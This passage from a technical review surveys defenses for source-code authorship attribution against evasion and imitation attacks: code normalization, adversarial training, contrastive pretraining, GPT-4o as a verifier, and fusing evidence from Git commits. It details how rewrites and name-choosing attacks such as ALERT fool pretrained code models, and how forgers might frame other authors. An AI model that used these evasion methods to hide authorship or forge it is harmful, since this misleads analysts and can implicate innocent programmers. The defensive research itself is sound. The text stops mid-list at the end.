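The list comes from the 2019 attack. Wang and colleagues count 42 rewrites in that attack because they count each option of a rewrite separately, and FastNorm covers 35 of them. Where the attack can go both ways, FastNorm keeps one direction. These are the main rules:

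| What authors vary | Standard form |
|---|---|
| `for` or `while` | `while` |
| several conditions in one `if` | one condition per `if` |
| arrays and C-style strings | C++ `vector` and `string` objects |
| number types | `long long` and `double` |
| `true` and `false`, or 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| home-made type names | the original types |
| C or C++ functions for input and output | C++ |
| input and output through files or standard streams | standard streams |
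| unused functions and global variables | deleted |
| braces around a single statement | deleted |
| `return 0` at the end of `main` | always present |

Some of these changes could alter what a program does. For example, a number that overflows an `int` may fit into a `long long`. This matters less for a defender than for an attacker, since nobody has to run the normalized file.

Suppose Alice wrote this:

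```cpp
for (i = n; i > 0; i--)
    printf("%d", ans[i]);
bool done = 0;
```

An attacker applies three rewrites to hide her authorship, `for` to `while`, `printf` to `cout` and 0 to `false`:

```cpp
i = n;
while (i > 0) {
    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
bool done = false;
```

FastNorm turns the `for` loop in Alice's version into a `while` loop, then replaces `printf` with `cout`, and stops. In the attacker's version it only has to change `false` back to 0. Both end up as the same file:

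```cpp
i = n;
while (i > 0) {
    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
bool done = 0;
```

To show that the loop always stops, Wang and colleagues give each file a score, the sum of 16 counts. Three of these are the numbers of `for` loops, C-style input and output calls, and Boolean values such as `false`. These three counts add up to 2 for Alice's original, 1 for the attacker's version and 0 for the standard form. FastNorm uses only rewrites that lower the score by at least one, and the score cannot fall below zero, so a file with score s needs at most s steps.

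The proof does not quite fit the rules as listed. One of the 16 counts is the number of loop variables declared outside a loop's header. Converting `for (int i = 0; ...)` to a `while` loop moves the declaration out of the header, so that count rises while another falls. FastNorm still stops, because none of its rules creates a new `for` loop, but its output may depend on the order in which it applies the rules. A variable declared on an earlier line could end up as `int i; i = 0;` or as `int i = 0;`, depending on whether FastNorm moves the declaration into the header before it converts the loop. Two versions of a program can therefore come out slightly different.

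### Names and function calls

The seven rewrites that FastNorm ignores are of two kinds. One is inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's code. This is harmless in a contest file, but in a larger project other files may call the same function, and removing the function would break them.

The other is renaming functions and variables to match a chosen author's habits. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for leaving names unchanged. First, an attacker who has studied the target's code may know the target's habits better than the defender does, and they consider evasion inevitable in that case. Second, a normalizer that replaced all names would destroy much of the real evidence about the author. In the graph, free renaming would merge a great many components.

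Borrowed names, constants and type definitions accounted for nearly half of what the rewrites achieved against DL-CAIS in 2019, and FastNorm undoes only the type definitions. In the two list-summing functions from the start of this report, it would convert both loops to the same kind and remove Alice's spare braces. Her `sum_positive` and `total` would still differ from Bob's `sumPos` and `s`, and his conditional operator would remain. FastNorm leaves these features in place whether they are genuine or forged.

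### Why merging need not lose anything

Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the best normalized model and the best adversarially trained model have the same robust accuracy when rewrites are reversible, meaning that an attacker who can turn p into p′ can also turn p′ back into p. This holds even though normalization forces one label on all versions of a program, while adversarial training leaves the model free to label each version separately.

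The proof builds a new model from the best adversarially trained model. Among the labels that the trained model uses in a component, the new model picks the one that is right for the most files and gives it to the whole component. If the new model fails on a file p, it gives the wrong label to some version p′ that the attacker can reach. The new model only picks labels that the trained model uses in that component, so the trained model must give the same wrong label to some program q there. Since the rewrites are reversible, the attacker can get from p to q through p′, and the trained model therefore fails on p as well. The new model fails only where the trained one does, so its robust accuracy is at least as high.

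The 2019 attack's list of rewrites cannot reverse several of FastNorm's rules. For example, it can turn `int` into `long long` but not the other way. The 2022 conference version, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues), restates the theorem so that it merges only programs that the attacker can turn into each other. Even without this restriction, one-way rules do little harm if every program in a component ends up in the same standard form. The attacker can reach that form too, because FastNorm uses only the attacker's own rewrites. A model that classifies a file correctly under attack must then also classify its standard form correctly, and the standard form can have only one label.

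The theorem assumes an exact normalizer, a training attack that always finds the worst version, and a model that can learn any labelling. Wang and colleagues also show that normalization can make learning easier. Suppose a simple model adds up points for each feature, and two library calls do the same job. The model counts the points twice for a program that uses both calls. In their five-feature example, no such scoring is right for every version of every input, but a correct scoring exists once the two calls count as one.

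### Results against the search attack

The test reused the Code Jam files, the splits and the two models from the 2019 attack, with DL-CAIS as the recurrent network. The table gives the percentage of test files that each model labelled correctly. The matched attack uses only the 35 rewrites that FastNorm covers, and the full attack uses all 42. The adaptive attack starts from the standard form and uses only the other seven.

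| Test files | Forest, undefended | Forest, normalized | Network, undefended | Network, normalized | Network, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 76.7 |
| Matched attack | 13.2 | 72.3 | 21.1 | 73.7 | 30.8 |
| Full attack | 0.8 | 70.2 | 0.9 | 71.5 | 25.1 |
| Adaptive attack | 10.2 | 37.3 | 21.1 | 49.9 | 26.2 |

With a perfect normalizer, the matched attack would have no effect. FastNorm comes fairly close, as the forest loses 3.8 points and the network 5.0. Wang and colleagues also measured how far the full attack moved a file's features, relative to their size. Normalization cut the shift from 61.4% to 14.3% for the network and from 21.4% to 6.8% for the forest.

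The full attack does much less damage than the adaptive one, even though it includes the same seven rewrites. Its search probably did not take the normalizer into account, so much of the search would have gone to changes that FastNorm undid.

Wang and colleagues describe the attacks more carefully in the conference version. An attacker who runs every trial through the normalizer, but has only the rewrites that FastNorm covers, gains almost nothing, and the models still label 70.5% and 71.2% of files correctly. With all 42 rewrites, the same attacker lowers the forest's accuracy to 37.3% and the network's to 49.9%. The table gives the same two figures for an attack that is described differently, but the two attacks are nearly equivalent against a normalized model because the 35 rewrites that FastNorm covers achieve little. The undefended models fall to about 1% when the attacker has all 42.

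The adaptive figures are the better measure of the defense, since a defender can hardly keep a published normalizer secret. By the formula given earlier, the adaptive attacker hides the author of about 51% of the files that the forest had labelled correctly, and about 37% of those the network had. The forest's result has an error margin of 13.3 points, compared with 7.4 for the network, so it may depend heavily on the task. The table counts any wrong label as a failure, so it does not show how often an attacker could get a file attributed to a chosen person. Renaming is the rewrite best suited to that, and FastNorm leaves it available to the attacker.

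Normalization lowers clean accuracy by 14.3 points for the forest and 9.7 for the network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off they derive from the graph, but that explanation is doubtful for these files. The trade-off lowers accuracy only where different authors' programs fall into the same component, and two 74-line contest solutions will rarely be identical apart from the listed rewrites, especially as FastNorm keeps the names. More likely, the models lost useful clues and had only seven files per author from which to learn others. If so, more training files or a better model could recover some of the lost accuracy, which would be impossible if the graph set the limit.

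### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training did badly in this comparison, largely because searching for the worst version of a training example is slow for code. The search takes minutes per file and runs mostly on ordinary processors, whereas for images it takes a few quick calculations on a graphics processor. The standard method repeats this search at every training step. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the worst version is PSPACE-hard in general, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

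They therefore took several shortcuts. They started from the ordinary network instead of training a new one, and they made new attacked files once per pass through the data instead of at every step. They also cut the search depth from 25 to 5 and the random trials at each point from 50 to 10. This training still took more than 20 days on a machine with 72 processor cores, while ordinary training and normalizing the whole dataset each took less than 12 hours.

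After ten passes, the network was right on about 60% of files under the weakened search and 25.1% under the full search. It had learned to resist the versions that a short search finds, but the full search found others. FastNorm avoids this problem for the rewrites it covers, because it turns a `while` loop into the same standard form no matter how long the attacker spent choosing it.

Under Theorem 1, ideal adversarial training would do as well as ideal normalization if the rewrites were reversible. The 46-point gap under the full attack therefore reflects the shortcuts taken in practical adversarial training more than a weakness in the approach itself. Wang and colleagues did not include RoPGen, which avoids the slow search. A real attacker can usually use far more computation on one file than a defender can use on each of thousands, so the attacks used in training are likely to remain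 weaker than real ones.

A defender can also combine the two defenses by normalizing the reversible rewrites and training against the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this on malware detection, with a model whose only input is which of 22,761 Windows library functions a program calls. Their attacker can swap a call for an equivalent one, which is reversible, and can add useless calls, which is not. The researchers treat each of about 2,000 groups of equivalent calls as a single feature, then train the model against added calls.

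Under attack, the combined model missed 5.5% of malware, compared with 27.9% for adversarial training alone and 100% for an undefended model. It also raised false alarms on 11.9% of harmless programs, up from 10.0% for the undefended model. Most evasions of adversarial training alone came from an attack too slow to use during training, so the weak-attack problem appeared here too. For authorship, Wang and colleagues tested normalization and adversarial training only separately. Renaming would be an obvious rewrite to train against in a combined model, with FastNorm handling the others.

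### Standard forms that remove names

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had several language models solve the same 257 short Python problems, then ran the solutions through a normalizer that replaces the names of local variables and parameters with `v_0`, `v_1` and so on. The normalizer also deletes comments, documentation and type annotations, and reprints the program from its syntax tree, which standardizes the layout. The normalized solutions passed exactly the same tests as the originals.

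Barkhordar and Thapa then trained a simple classifier to pick which of two solutions to a problem came from a given model, where guessing would be right half the time. On the original code, it was right in 74–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On normalized code, it was right in 93–96% of cases when one of the two models was GPT-5, but only in 58–83% for the other pairs. Some evidence of authorship therefore remains without names or comments, but part of it is length. When GPT-5 was paired with either of two other models, choosing the longer normalized solution identified GPT-5's code about 85% of the time. An imitator could easily pad or shorten a program.

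Components also merged in the study. After normalization, the two programs were identical in 7–11% of the pairs involving GPT-5 and in 26–33% of the pairs from three other pairings. Barkhordar and Thapa left these pairs out of the accuracy figures because nothing could tell the programs' authors apart. The five main models' solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so the effect should be much smaller for longer files.

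JavaScript tools that compress code for the web also put it into a kind of standard form. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 language models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. On the original programs, the best classifier reached 95.8% accuracy with five candidate models and 88.5% with twenty. Accuracy was 91% on minified code, which has no comments or spare whitespace, and 93% on code whose names a tool had systematically shortened. Tihanyi and colleagues attribute this resilience to data flow, or how values pass between parts of a program, which such tools mostly preserve.

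Neither study included an attacker trying to imitate another author, and the authors in both were language models, which can supply thousands of samples each. Human authors supply far fewer, and the evidence on normalization for them comes from contest files. Results on contest files may not carry over to other kinds of code. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth (2026) trained CodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of source code, to identify authors. It was right on 92.6% of Code Jam files with ten candidates and on 70.7% with a thousand. On assignments by 690 students it was right 0.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

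The students had handed in only three or four programs each, so the model had little to learn from even before normalization. Each assignment also had a single expected solution. Short programs with one expected solution are the most likely to become identical in standard form, so a teacher who normalized them would probably lose much of the little evidence there was.

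## Pretrained and contrastive models of authorship

FastNorm does not change names, so an imitator can exploit them. Pretrained models may help. They learn from millions of programs before they see any labeled by author, and contrastive training can make them depend less on names without deleting any. So far the gain for authorship attribution has been small. When GPT-4o rewrote programs to hide their authors, it fooled CodeBERT 17.8% of the time and a contrastively trained version 15.7% of the time.

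CodeBERT was pretrained on 8.5 million functions in six programming languages, about a quarter of them with comments. In pretraining, the network learns to predict words and symbols that have been blanked out. Fine-tuning adds an output layer with one score per author and continues training on files labeled by author.

### Anchors, positives and negatives

Contrastive training works on embeddings. Each step takes one program as the anchor, a second program that should count as similar (the positive) and a number of programs that should not (the negatives). The network turns each program into an embedding, and the training moves the positive towards the anchor and the negatives away from it. A common loss for this is InfoNCE:

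L = −log [ exp(q·k₊ / t) / ( exp(q·k₊ / t) + exp(q·k₁ / t) + … + exp(q·kₙ / t) ) ].

Here q is the anchor's embedding, k₊ the positive's, and k₁ to kₙ those of the negatives. The dot product q·k multiplies the corresponding numbers in two embeddings and adds the products, so it is large when the embeddings point the same way. The temperature t controls how much the closest programs dominate.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the anchor is (1, 0) and t is 0.1:

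| Program | Embedding | Similarity to anchor | exp(similarity / t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 2,981 |
| Negative 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 403 |
| Negative 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The fraction is 2,981 / 3,385 = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the first negative were at (0.96, 0.28), closer to the anchor than the positive is, the fraction would drop to 0.17 and the loss would rise to 1.78. The loss acts almost entirely on the negative most similar to the anchor.

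What a contrastive model learns depends on how the positives are chosen. If the anchor is Alice's `sum_positive` and the positive is the same function with different variable names, the model learns to ignore variable names. If the positive is instead another program by Alice, and Bob's `sumPos` is a negative, the model learns to detect features that Alice's programs share, which may well include her naming style.

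### Rewritten copies of the same program

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used rewritten copies as positives in *ContraBERT*, though not for authorship. They had found that renaming variables easily misled CodeBERT when it searched for programs that solve the same problem. When eight variables were given random new names, it got right only about 40% of the cases it had got right before.

ContraBERT continues the pretraining of CodeBERT, or of the related GraphCodeBERT, with nine kinds of rewrite. Four alter a function's comment, for example by translating it into German and back. The other five are renaming the function, renaming variables, inserting an unused statement, swapping two independent lines, and deleting a random line. Deleting a line can change what the program does. The contrastive loss uses the embeddings of 65,536 recently processed functions as negatives. ContraBERT also keeps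 training on filling in blanked-out code, and its total loss is that task's loss plus half the contrastive loss.

The ContraBERT model built on CodeBERT kept 65% of its correct answers after eight variables were renamed. When Liu and colleagues trained it on the other eight rewrites but not variable renaming, it kept 29%, no better than ordinary CodeBERT. Leaving out any other single rewrite lowered the result by at most about three points. As with RoPGen, the model mostly learned to resist the rewrite it had trained on.

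This training seems poorly suited to authorship. Alice's function with Bob's variable names is a positive for her original, so the training draws the two embeddings together. If it succeeded completely, her choice of names would not affect the embedding. Liu and colleagues also found that solutions to the same problem formed tighter clusters after the training, even when different people had written them, whereas an authorship model needs to separate solutions by different people.

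In practice much of the style survives. The loss only requires a rewritten copy to be closer to the original than thousands of other functions are, so the two embeddings can still differ. The rewrites also leave loops, conditionals, types and library calls unchanged. Training the model to fill in blanks helps preserve style, because a model that ignores names cannot restore a missing one. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that filling in blanks matters. A CodeBERT model that continued its pretraining with the contrastive loss alone translated 34.6% of Java test functions into C# exactly, compared with 59.0% for both ordinary CodeBERT and the full ContraBERT.

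Fine-tuning on author labels then adjusts the weights again, and the model can relearn any habit that separates the authors. The pretraining may still provide a better starting point. With only a few files per author, an ordinary model can fit the labels quickly by relying on names, while ContraBERT starts out relying more on other features.

### Tests on 463 programmers

Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models on six datasets, which together contain 12,000 files by 463 programmers. Five of the datasets come from Code Jam and GitHub. The sixth contains 4,753 solutions by 198 users of LeetCode, a programming practice site. These solutions are short, span six languages, and are unevenly distributed among the users.

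Contrastive pretraining did not erase the authors' styles. On LeetCode, ContraBERT reached a clean accuracy of 66%, compared with 60% for CodeBERT. On the Code Jam C++ files it did worse, 94% against 98%, but that is a gap of about six files in a set of only 160. The two models were within a point of each other everywhere else. The version of ContraBERT built on GraphCodeBERT was always within two points of GraphCodeBERT itself.

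Dipongkor and colleagues ran a hiding attack on the LeetCode solutions. They took 4,072 files that at least one pretrained model had labelled correctly and had GPT-4o apply each of the attack's 28 rewrites to every file separately. LeetCode's tests accepted 42% of the resulting 114,016 programs, and 35,498 also passed a check that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other. The success rate against each model covers only rewritten versions of files that the model had labelled correctly. The last column applies the robust accuracy formula given earlier.

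| Model | Clean accuracy, LeetCode | Attack success | Approximate accuracy after one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN (not pretrained) | 32 | 42.18 | 19 |
| CodeBERT | 60 | 17.83 | 49 |
| ContraBERT, from CodeBERT | 66 | 15.72 | 56 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 66 | 17.92 | 54 |
| ContraBERT, from GraphCodeBERT | 66 | 16.64 | 55 |
| UniXcoder | 68 | 25.42 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 74 | 28.74 | 53 |
| Code Llama | 69 | 56.57 | 30 |

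Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that the more accurate models are also easier to attack. But the six fully fine-tuned models are within seven points of each other in accuracy under attack, because DeepSeek-Coder's higher clean accuracy makes up for most of its extra losses. Code Llama, the exception, has 7 billion parameters, too many for the researchers' hardware, so they trained only about 0.24% as many and left the rest fixed. They suggest that this explains its poor result. A model that has barely adapted to the task may well depend on a few fragile clues.

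Contrastive pretraining gives an advantage of 2.1 points for the CodeBERT pair and 1.3 for the GraphCodeBERT pair. On files that all six fully trained models had labelled correctly, the advantage is 2.4 and 0.6 points. Dipongkor and colleagues report substantially lower attack success rates for three rewrites used in ContraBERT's pretraining (renaming variables, renaming functions and reordering statements). The gain is therefore concentrated in the rewrites that pretraining covered and is small for the other twenty or so.

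They say this is because contrastive training forces the model to rely on structure, but their evidence is indirect. They also measured how much each model relied on 14 kinds of code element, such as comments, keywords and names. The four smallest models, contrastive or not, relied on them fairly evenly, while the larger models and PbNN relied mostly on a few kinds. They think an even spread protects a model because each rewrite leaves some kinds of element unchanged. But the typical rewrite changed 11 of the 14 kinds, and an attacker who combined two or three rewrites might change all of them.

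These success rates are averages over single rewrites, chosen without looking at the model's answers. An attacker who tried every rewrite and kept one that worked would do better, as would one who chose new names carefully. The ALERT attack uses the model's public base version to suggest natural-looking names, then starts with the variables whose replacement most lowers the model's confidence in the true author. Renaming by GPT-4o succeeded in 18–25% of cases, depending on the model, while ALERT succeeded in 67–80% against five models, including both versions of ContraBERT. Training on random names evidently gives little protection against well-chosen ones.

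Dipongkor and colleagues consider ALERT impractical because a real attacker would not know which base model the analyst had used. That uncertainty is weak protection, because the base models are free to download and few enough to try one by one.

### A guarantee against renaming

A better search can always find names that an earlier one missed, so a guarantee that no choice of names can change the answer would be useful. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for a limited number of names. Its method, EnBecome, needs no training and works with any model. It makes 100 copies of the program, scrambles a random 90% of the names in each by inserting, replacing or deleting characters, and returns the model's most common answer.

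Suppose a program has ten names, so each copy keeps one intact and scrambles nine. If an attacker changes four of the ten, the copies of the original and of the attacked program can differ only when the intact name is one of those four, which happens 40% of the time. The attack can therefore lower the share of correct votes by at most 40 points. If 100 copies of the original all got the right answer, the true share among all possible copies is at least 93% with high confidence. At least 53% then remains after the attack, so the right answer keeps its majority whatever the four new names are. With five changed names, the guarantee fails because the lower bound falls to 43%.

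In general, with h names of which each copy keeps k, an attacker who changes r of them can affect a share

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

of the copies, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The published guarantee is weaker than it looks. The argument for it requires that a scrambled name reveal nothing about the original, but `sumPos` with one letter changed is still recognisable. Han and colleagues also subtract less than β, because they multiply it by an estimate of the share of correct votes. This is valid only if the model is right no more often on copies that show one of the changed names than on the others, and nothing ensures that. Subtracting β itself would shrink the guarantee somewhat.

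Even as published, it covers only renaming, with an average of 1.63 of 6.55 names covered in one task and 2.39 of 8.20 in another. Han and colleagues tested it on finding defects, recognising programs that do the same thing and classifying programs by function, but not on authorship.

The voting itself did well on those tasks. Averaged over three attacks, a defect detector misclassified 42.4% of attacked programs without a defense, 21.8% after training with RoPGen and 9.7% with EnBecome. RoPGen also needed about 39 hours of preparation on the defect detector, far more than Li and colleagues had reported for PbNN, though with different data and a different model.

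Authorship attribution would probably be harder for EnBecome than defect detection. Whether a function has a defect does not depend on its names, so scrambling them removes mostly noise, but for an authorship model it removes some of the evidence that FastNorm was designed to keep. An imitator of Bob also has reason to rename everything, and the guarantee covers only about two names.

### Different programs by the same author

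Contrastive training targets style directly when it treats programs by the same author as positives. *OCEAN* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2024) trains the pretrained model UniXcoder this way. Its loss has the same form as InfoNCE, except that the numerator sums over all programs in the batch by the anchor's author. The trained model classifies two pieces of code as having the same author if their embeddings are similar enough.

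Authorship verification checks whether a particular person wrote a piece of code, which is a different task from picking the author from a list. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out that a negative answer does not have to identify the real author. Verification suits an analyst whose suspect may not be on any list, or project maintainers checking whether a new commit came from the contributor it names. A verifier also needs only a sample of a newcomer's code, so it does not have to be retrained.

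On Code Jam source files, OCEAN reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the best earlier verifier. Mächtle and colleagues also built a more realistic test, training on 464 open-source libraries and testing on seven other projects, including Bitcoin and OpenSSH. Both functions in each pair came from the same project, so that subject matter would not reveal whether they had the same author. OCEAN's AUC was 0.94 on source code and 0.82–0.86 on functions decompiled into approximate C, depending on the compiler's optimization setting.

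A model with a high AUC still needs a threshold for declaring a match. Mächtle and colleagues propose treating a similarity above 0.72 as a match. In their data, the median similarity for two functions by different authors was 0.73, so this threshold would attribute more than half of such pairs to a single author. That error rate is unacceptable for someone accused of writing malware, even when no attacker has tried to imitate them.

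The only robustness test varied the compiler's settings and included no code rewritten to imitate another author. OCEAN's training contains no imitations either, so the model can rely on names and other habits that are easy to copy. A defender could add imitations, using Alice's program rewritten in Bob's style as a positive for Alice's other work and Bob's program rewritten in Alice's style as a negative. This would be a contrastive version of RoPGen's first step, and it would share RoPGen's weakness against rewrites left out of training. Dipongkor and colleagues propose similar training but have not tried it.

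### Asking a general-purpose model

A large language model can also compare two programs without any training on authorship. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave eight models pairs of C++ contest files and asked whether the same person had written both. Of the 200 pairs, 100 had the same author and 100 had different authors. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with about 89% right. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always answered that the authors were different, and one Llama 2 model almost always answered that they were the same, so both scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

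Choi and colleagues used a tournament to match unsigned files to 500 GitHub authors, with one sample file per author. The model picked the most similar author in each group of 12, and the winners were regrouped until one was left. GPT-4o named the right author for 66% of C++ files, at about $1.58 per file. On Java files with 686 authors, GPT-4o was right 68.7% of the time and Gemini was right 50% of the time. Since each repository had a single contributor, the sample and the unsigned file may sometimes have come from the same project, and the project's subject could have helped the models identify the author.

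For the attack test, Choi and colleagues went back to pairs of contest files and rewrote one file in each pair. In the pairs by one author, the rewriting hid the author behind someone else's style, so the right answer was still "same". In the pairs by two authors, it made one person's file imitate the other's, and the right answer was "different". They used both the search attack of 2019 and RoPGen's style copying. Here are GPT-4o's correct answers with the most detailed of three prompts:

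| Files | Same author (of 100) | Different authors (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94 | 76 | 85.0% |
| Search attack | 56 | 75 | 65.5% |
| Search attack, with warning | 59 | 81 | 70.0% |
| Style copying | 44 | 74 | 59.0% |

The warning was a note in the prompt that someone might have altered the files to disguise their style, with a request to focus on traits that would survive such changes. It helped a little against the search attack but not against style copying.

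Choi and colleagues report the 65.5% as an attack success rate of 34.5% and compare it with the 77–81% that the search achieved against older models. This comparison makes GPT-4o look more robust than it is, because guessing gets half of these questions right, whereas the older models had to choose among 204 authors. Of the 34.5 points, 15 are mistakes that GPT-4o makes on unmodified files.

The two middle columns are more informative than the accuracy. Hiding worked well, since GPT-4o recognised 94 of 100 same-author pairs before the attack and only 44 after style copying. Imitation had almost no effect. GPT-4o wrongly matched 24 of 100 different-author pairs without an attack, and 25 or 26 when one file imitated the other's author. This is better news for someone a forger is trying to frame than the overall accuracy suggests. But the files were apparently prepared in advance, and a forger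 who could query GPT-4o might keep rewriting a file until it answered "same".

Several generations of much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. In this one study, average accuracy on unmodified pairs rose from 54% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 87% with GPT-4o, so the scores are probably well below what a current model could reach, though attackers can use newer models too.

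## Combining several kinds of evidence about the author

Most of the defenses described so far use one model to judge one source file. An analyst can also score several kinds of evidence separately, such as names, syntax, run-time behaviour and commit messages, and check whether they all point to the same person. The argument for this is that an imitator would have to match every kind at once, but it holds only if they do not fail together. In the fullest recent test, on changes to the Linux kernel, combining code with commit messages raised the AUC only from 0.931 to 0.932, and the real forgeries that the system found were not imitations of anyone's style.

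### When the channels fail together

Suppose an analyst accepts a file as Alice's only if three channels of evidence all match her, and that an imitation gets past each channel 40% of the time. If the channels fail independently, an imitation gets past all three 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. With ten channels, the figure would be about 0.01%.

Now suppose that 30% of imitations are good enough to beat every channel, perhaps because the attacker used a tool that copies names, syntax and comments together. On the other 70%, the channels fail independently, each with probability q. A single channel still fails 40% of the time if 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4, so q is 1/7. With k channels, the share of imitations that succeed is

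c + (1 − c) × qᵏ,

where c is the share that beats everything. For three channels this gives 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 30.2%, and no number of extra channels brings it below 30%. An analyst who tested the channels one at a time would see the same 40% in both cases. Requiring agreement also has a price for honest authors. If each channel wrongly rejects 5% of Alice's own files, independently, the three together reject 14%.

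Channels can fail together because they use the same features, as the 300 trees of the random forest do, or because an attacker makes them fail together. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three ways of combining defenses for neural networks, one of which combined three independent defenses. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with small changes to the input. An attacker who can query the whole system can keep searching until a rewrite beats every part.

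Authorship models differ in what they rely on. Dipongkor and colleagues found that UniXcoder relied mostly on names, Code Llama on keywords, and PbNN on comments and on preprocessor lines such as `#include`. An ensemble of the three might still identify the author after a rewrite that changed only names. But most of the rewrites in that study changed many kinds of code element at once, and the study measured each model separately, so it is unclear how often the models fail on the same file.

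The rule for combining scores also matters. If the analyst averages them, a very good match on one channel can make up for a poor match on another, so the imitator no longer has to match every channel. Systems that recognise people by several bodily traits have faced the same problem. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argued that such systems may be no safer than simpler ones, because they have more weak points and an intruder may need to fake only some of the traits.

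Say that genuine users score 0.9 on both face and fingerprint, that impostors score 0.3, and that the system accepts an average of 0.55 or more. An impostor with a perfect fake fingerprint and their own face averages 0.6 and gets in. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, objected that real fakes are rarely perfect. In their tests, fake fingers of gelatin or silicone and printed photographs of faces usually scored somewhere between impostors and genuine users. They model the score of a fake as

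S_fake = α × S_genuine + (1 − α) × S_impostor,

where α is a random number between 0 and 1 that reflects how good the fake is. With α = 0.5 the fake fingerprint scores 0.6, the average drops to 0.45, and the system rejects the impostor.

Code is probably closer to the worst case than fingerprints are. An attacker can copy Bob's variable names exactly, so α could be close to 1 for a channel that uses only names.

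### Joined features and separate scores

Defenders can combine evidence in two ways. In early fusion, the defender joins all the features into one input and trains one model on it. The model can learn connections between features, for example that Alice writes long comments only above short functions, but it may rely on whichever kind of evidence is easiest to learn and neglect the rest. In late fusion, a separate model scores each kind of evidence, and a rule combines the scores. The defender can see which kind of evidence triggered an alert and can choose a strict rule, but the separate models miss connections between kinds of evidence.

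Most authorship work that claims to use several kinds of evidence joins the features before classification (early fusion), and most of it reports accuracy only on code that has not been altered to fool the classifier. *AuthAttLyzer-V2* (Joshi, HajiHosseinKhani and Habibi Lashkari, 2024) extracts 54 features from C++ programs: 12 of layout, 25 of style, nine counts of short sequences of characters or words, four from the syntax tree and four from running or compiling the program. Its "ensemble" classifiers are collections of decision trees that all receive the same joined features, so an imitator does not have to pass a separate check for each feature, or even for each kind of feature.

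The best of these classifiers was right 81.2% of the time. That accuracy is harder to reach with more authors, and Joshi and colleagues give the number of authors as 3,000 in some places and eight in others. They report 24,000 programs, eight per author, which fits the larger number. The same classifier scored 70.8% without SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Explaining a prediction does not change it, so the gain probably came from using the explanations to select features. The first version of the tool, from 2022, included a defense against attacks, but Joshi and colleagues did not test the second version against attacks.

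Run-time behaviour is more promising to combine with style, because many rewrites don't change it. Renaming every variable, for example, has almost no effect on how long a program takes. *Integration of Static and Dynamic Code Stylometry Analysis for Programmer De-anonymization* (Wang, Ji and Wang, 2018) presents Sundae, a system that combines 74 style features of Python programs with measurements of function calls, running time and memory use. With 229 programmers and nine contest problems, Sundae beat the best earlier method by 45.65%. The paper describes it as robust, but only in the sense that its accuracy depends little on the number of candidates or the amount of training data. An imitator could still change some of the run-time evidence. For instance, the paper gives the choice between fixed and dynamic memory as an example of a habit that shows up in memory use, and swapping one for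 the other is among the 23 attributes in RoPGen's list.

Another option is a program dependence graph, which shows which statements depend on the results of others. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Using Hybrid Approach of Program Dependence Graph*, by Ullah, Wang and colleagues, combines such graphs with a neural network and reports better accuracy, precision and recall than earlier methods on C++, Java and C# programs. Using these graphs makes sense because renaming does not alter the dependencies, and swapping `for` and `while` should alter few of them. But the reported measures do not show how well the method works under imitation. The set of small networks by Guo and colleagues is still the only ensemble described here with results under a source-code imitation attack.

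### Comparing a change with its author's history

Large projects keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each change as a commit. A commit contains a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and a short message explaining the change. Git lets anyone type any name into the author field. Passwords and digital signatures can show which account approved a commit, but not who wrote it. An intruder with a stolen password can use the account.

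In *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, Ravich and Fire check each commit against the earlier commits of its claimed author, which is a form of authorship verification. They used 398,505 Linux kernel commits made by 4,474 developers from 2005 to 2026, and kept 672 of those developers for testing only. Before training, they removed email addresses, web links and sign-off lines from the messages and replaced numbers in the code with a placeholder. They trained three versions of UniXcoder contrastively, much as OCEAN does: one on messages, one on code, and one on both joined into a single text.

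The test used 13,440 pairs of commits, half of them by the same author. The AUC was 0.932 for the version that joined messages and code, 0.931 for messages alone, and 0.907 for code alone. Each figure has an error margin of about 0.01, so the joined version's lead over messages alone means very little. The joined version was at a slight disadvantage because it saw only the first 200 characters of each message, while the message-only version could see 3,000. With a limit of 3,000 for both, the joined version led by 0.0065, but both scores were lower than before. On ordinary commits, then, code adds little information about the author beyond what is in the message.

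The detector built on these models uses late fusion. The distance between two commits is 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings. For each new commit, the detector averages the distances to the 20 previous commits by the claimed author, once for messages and once for code. Authors with at least 100 earlier commits get a percentile instead, which says how unusual the commit is compared with that person's own record. The final score s depends on ℓ, the length of the diff in characters:

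- s = s_message if ℓ is below 1,000
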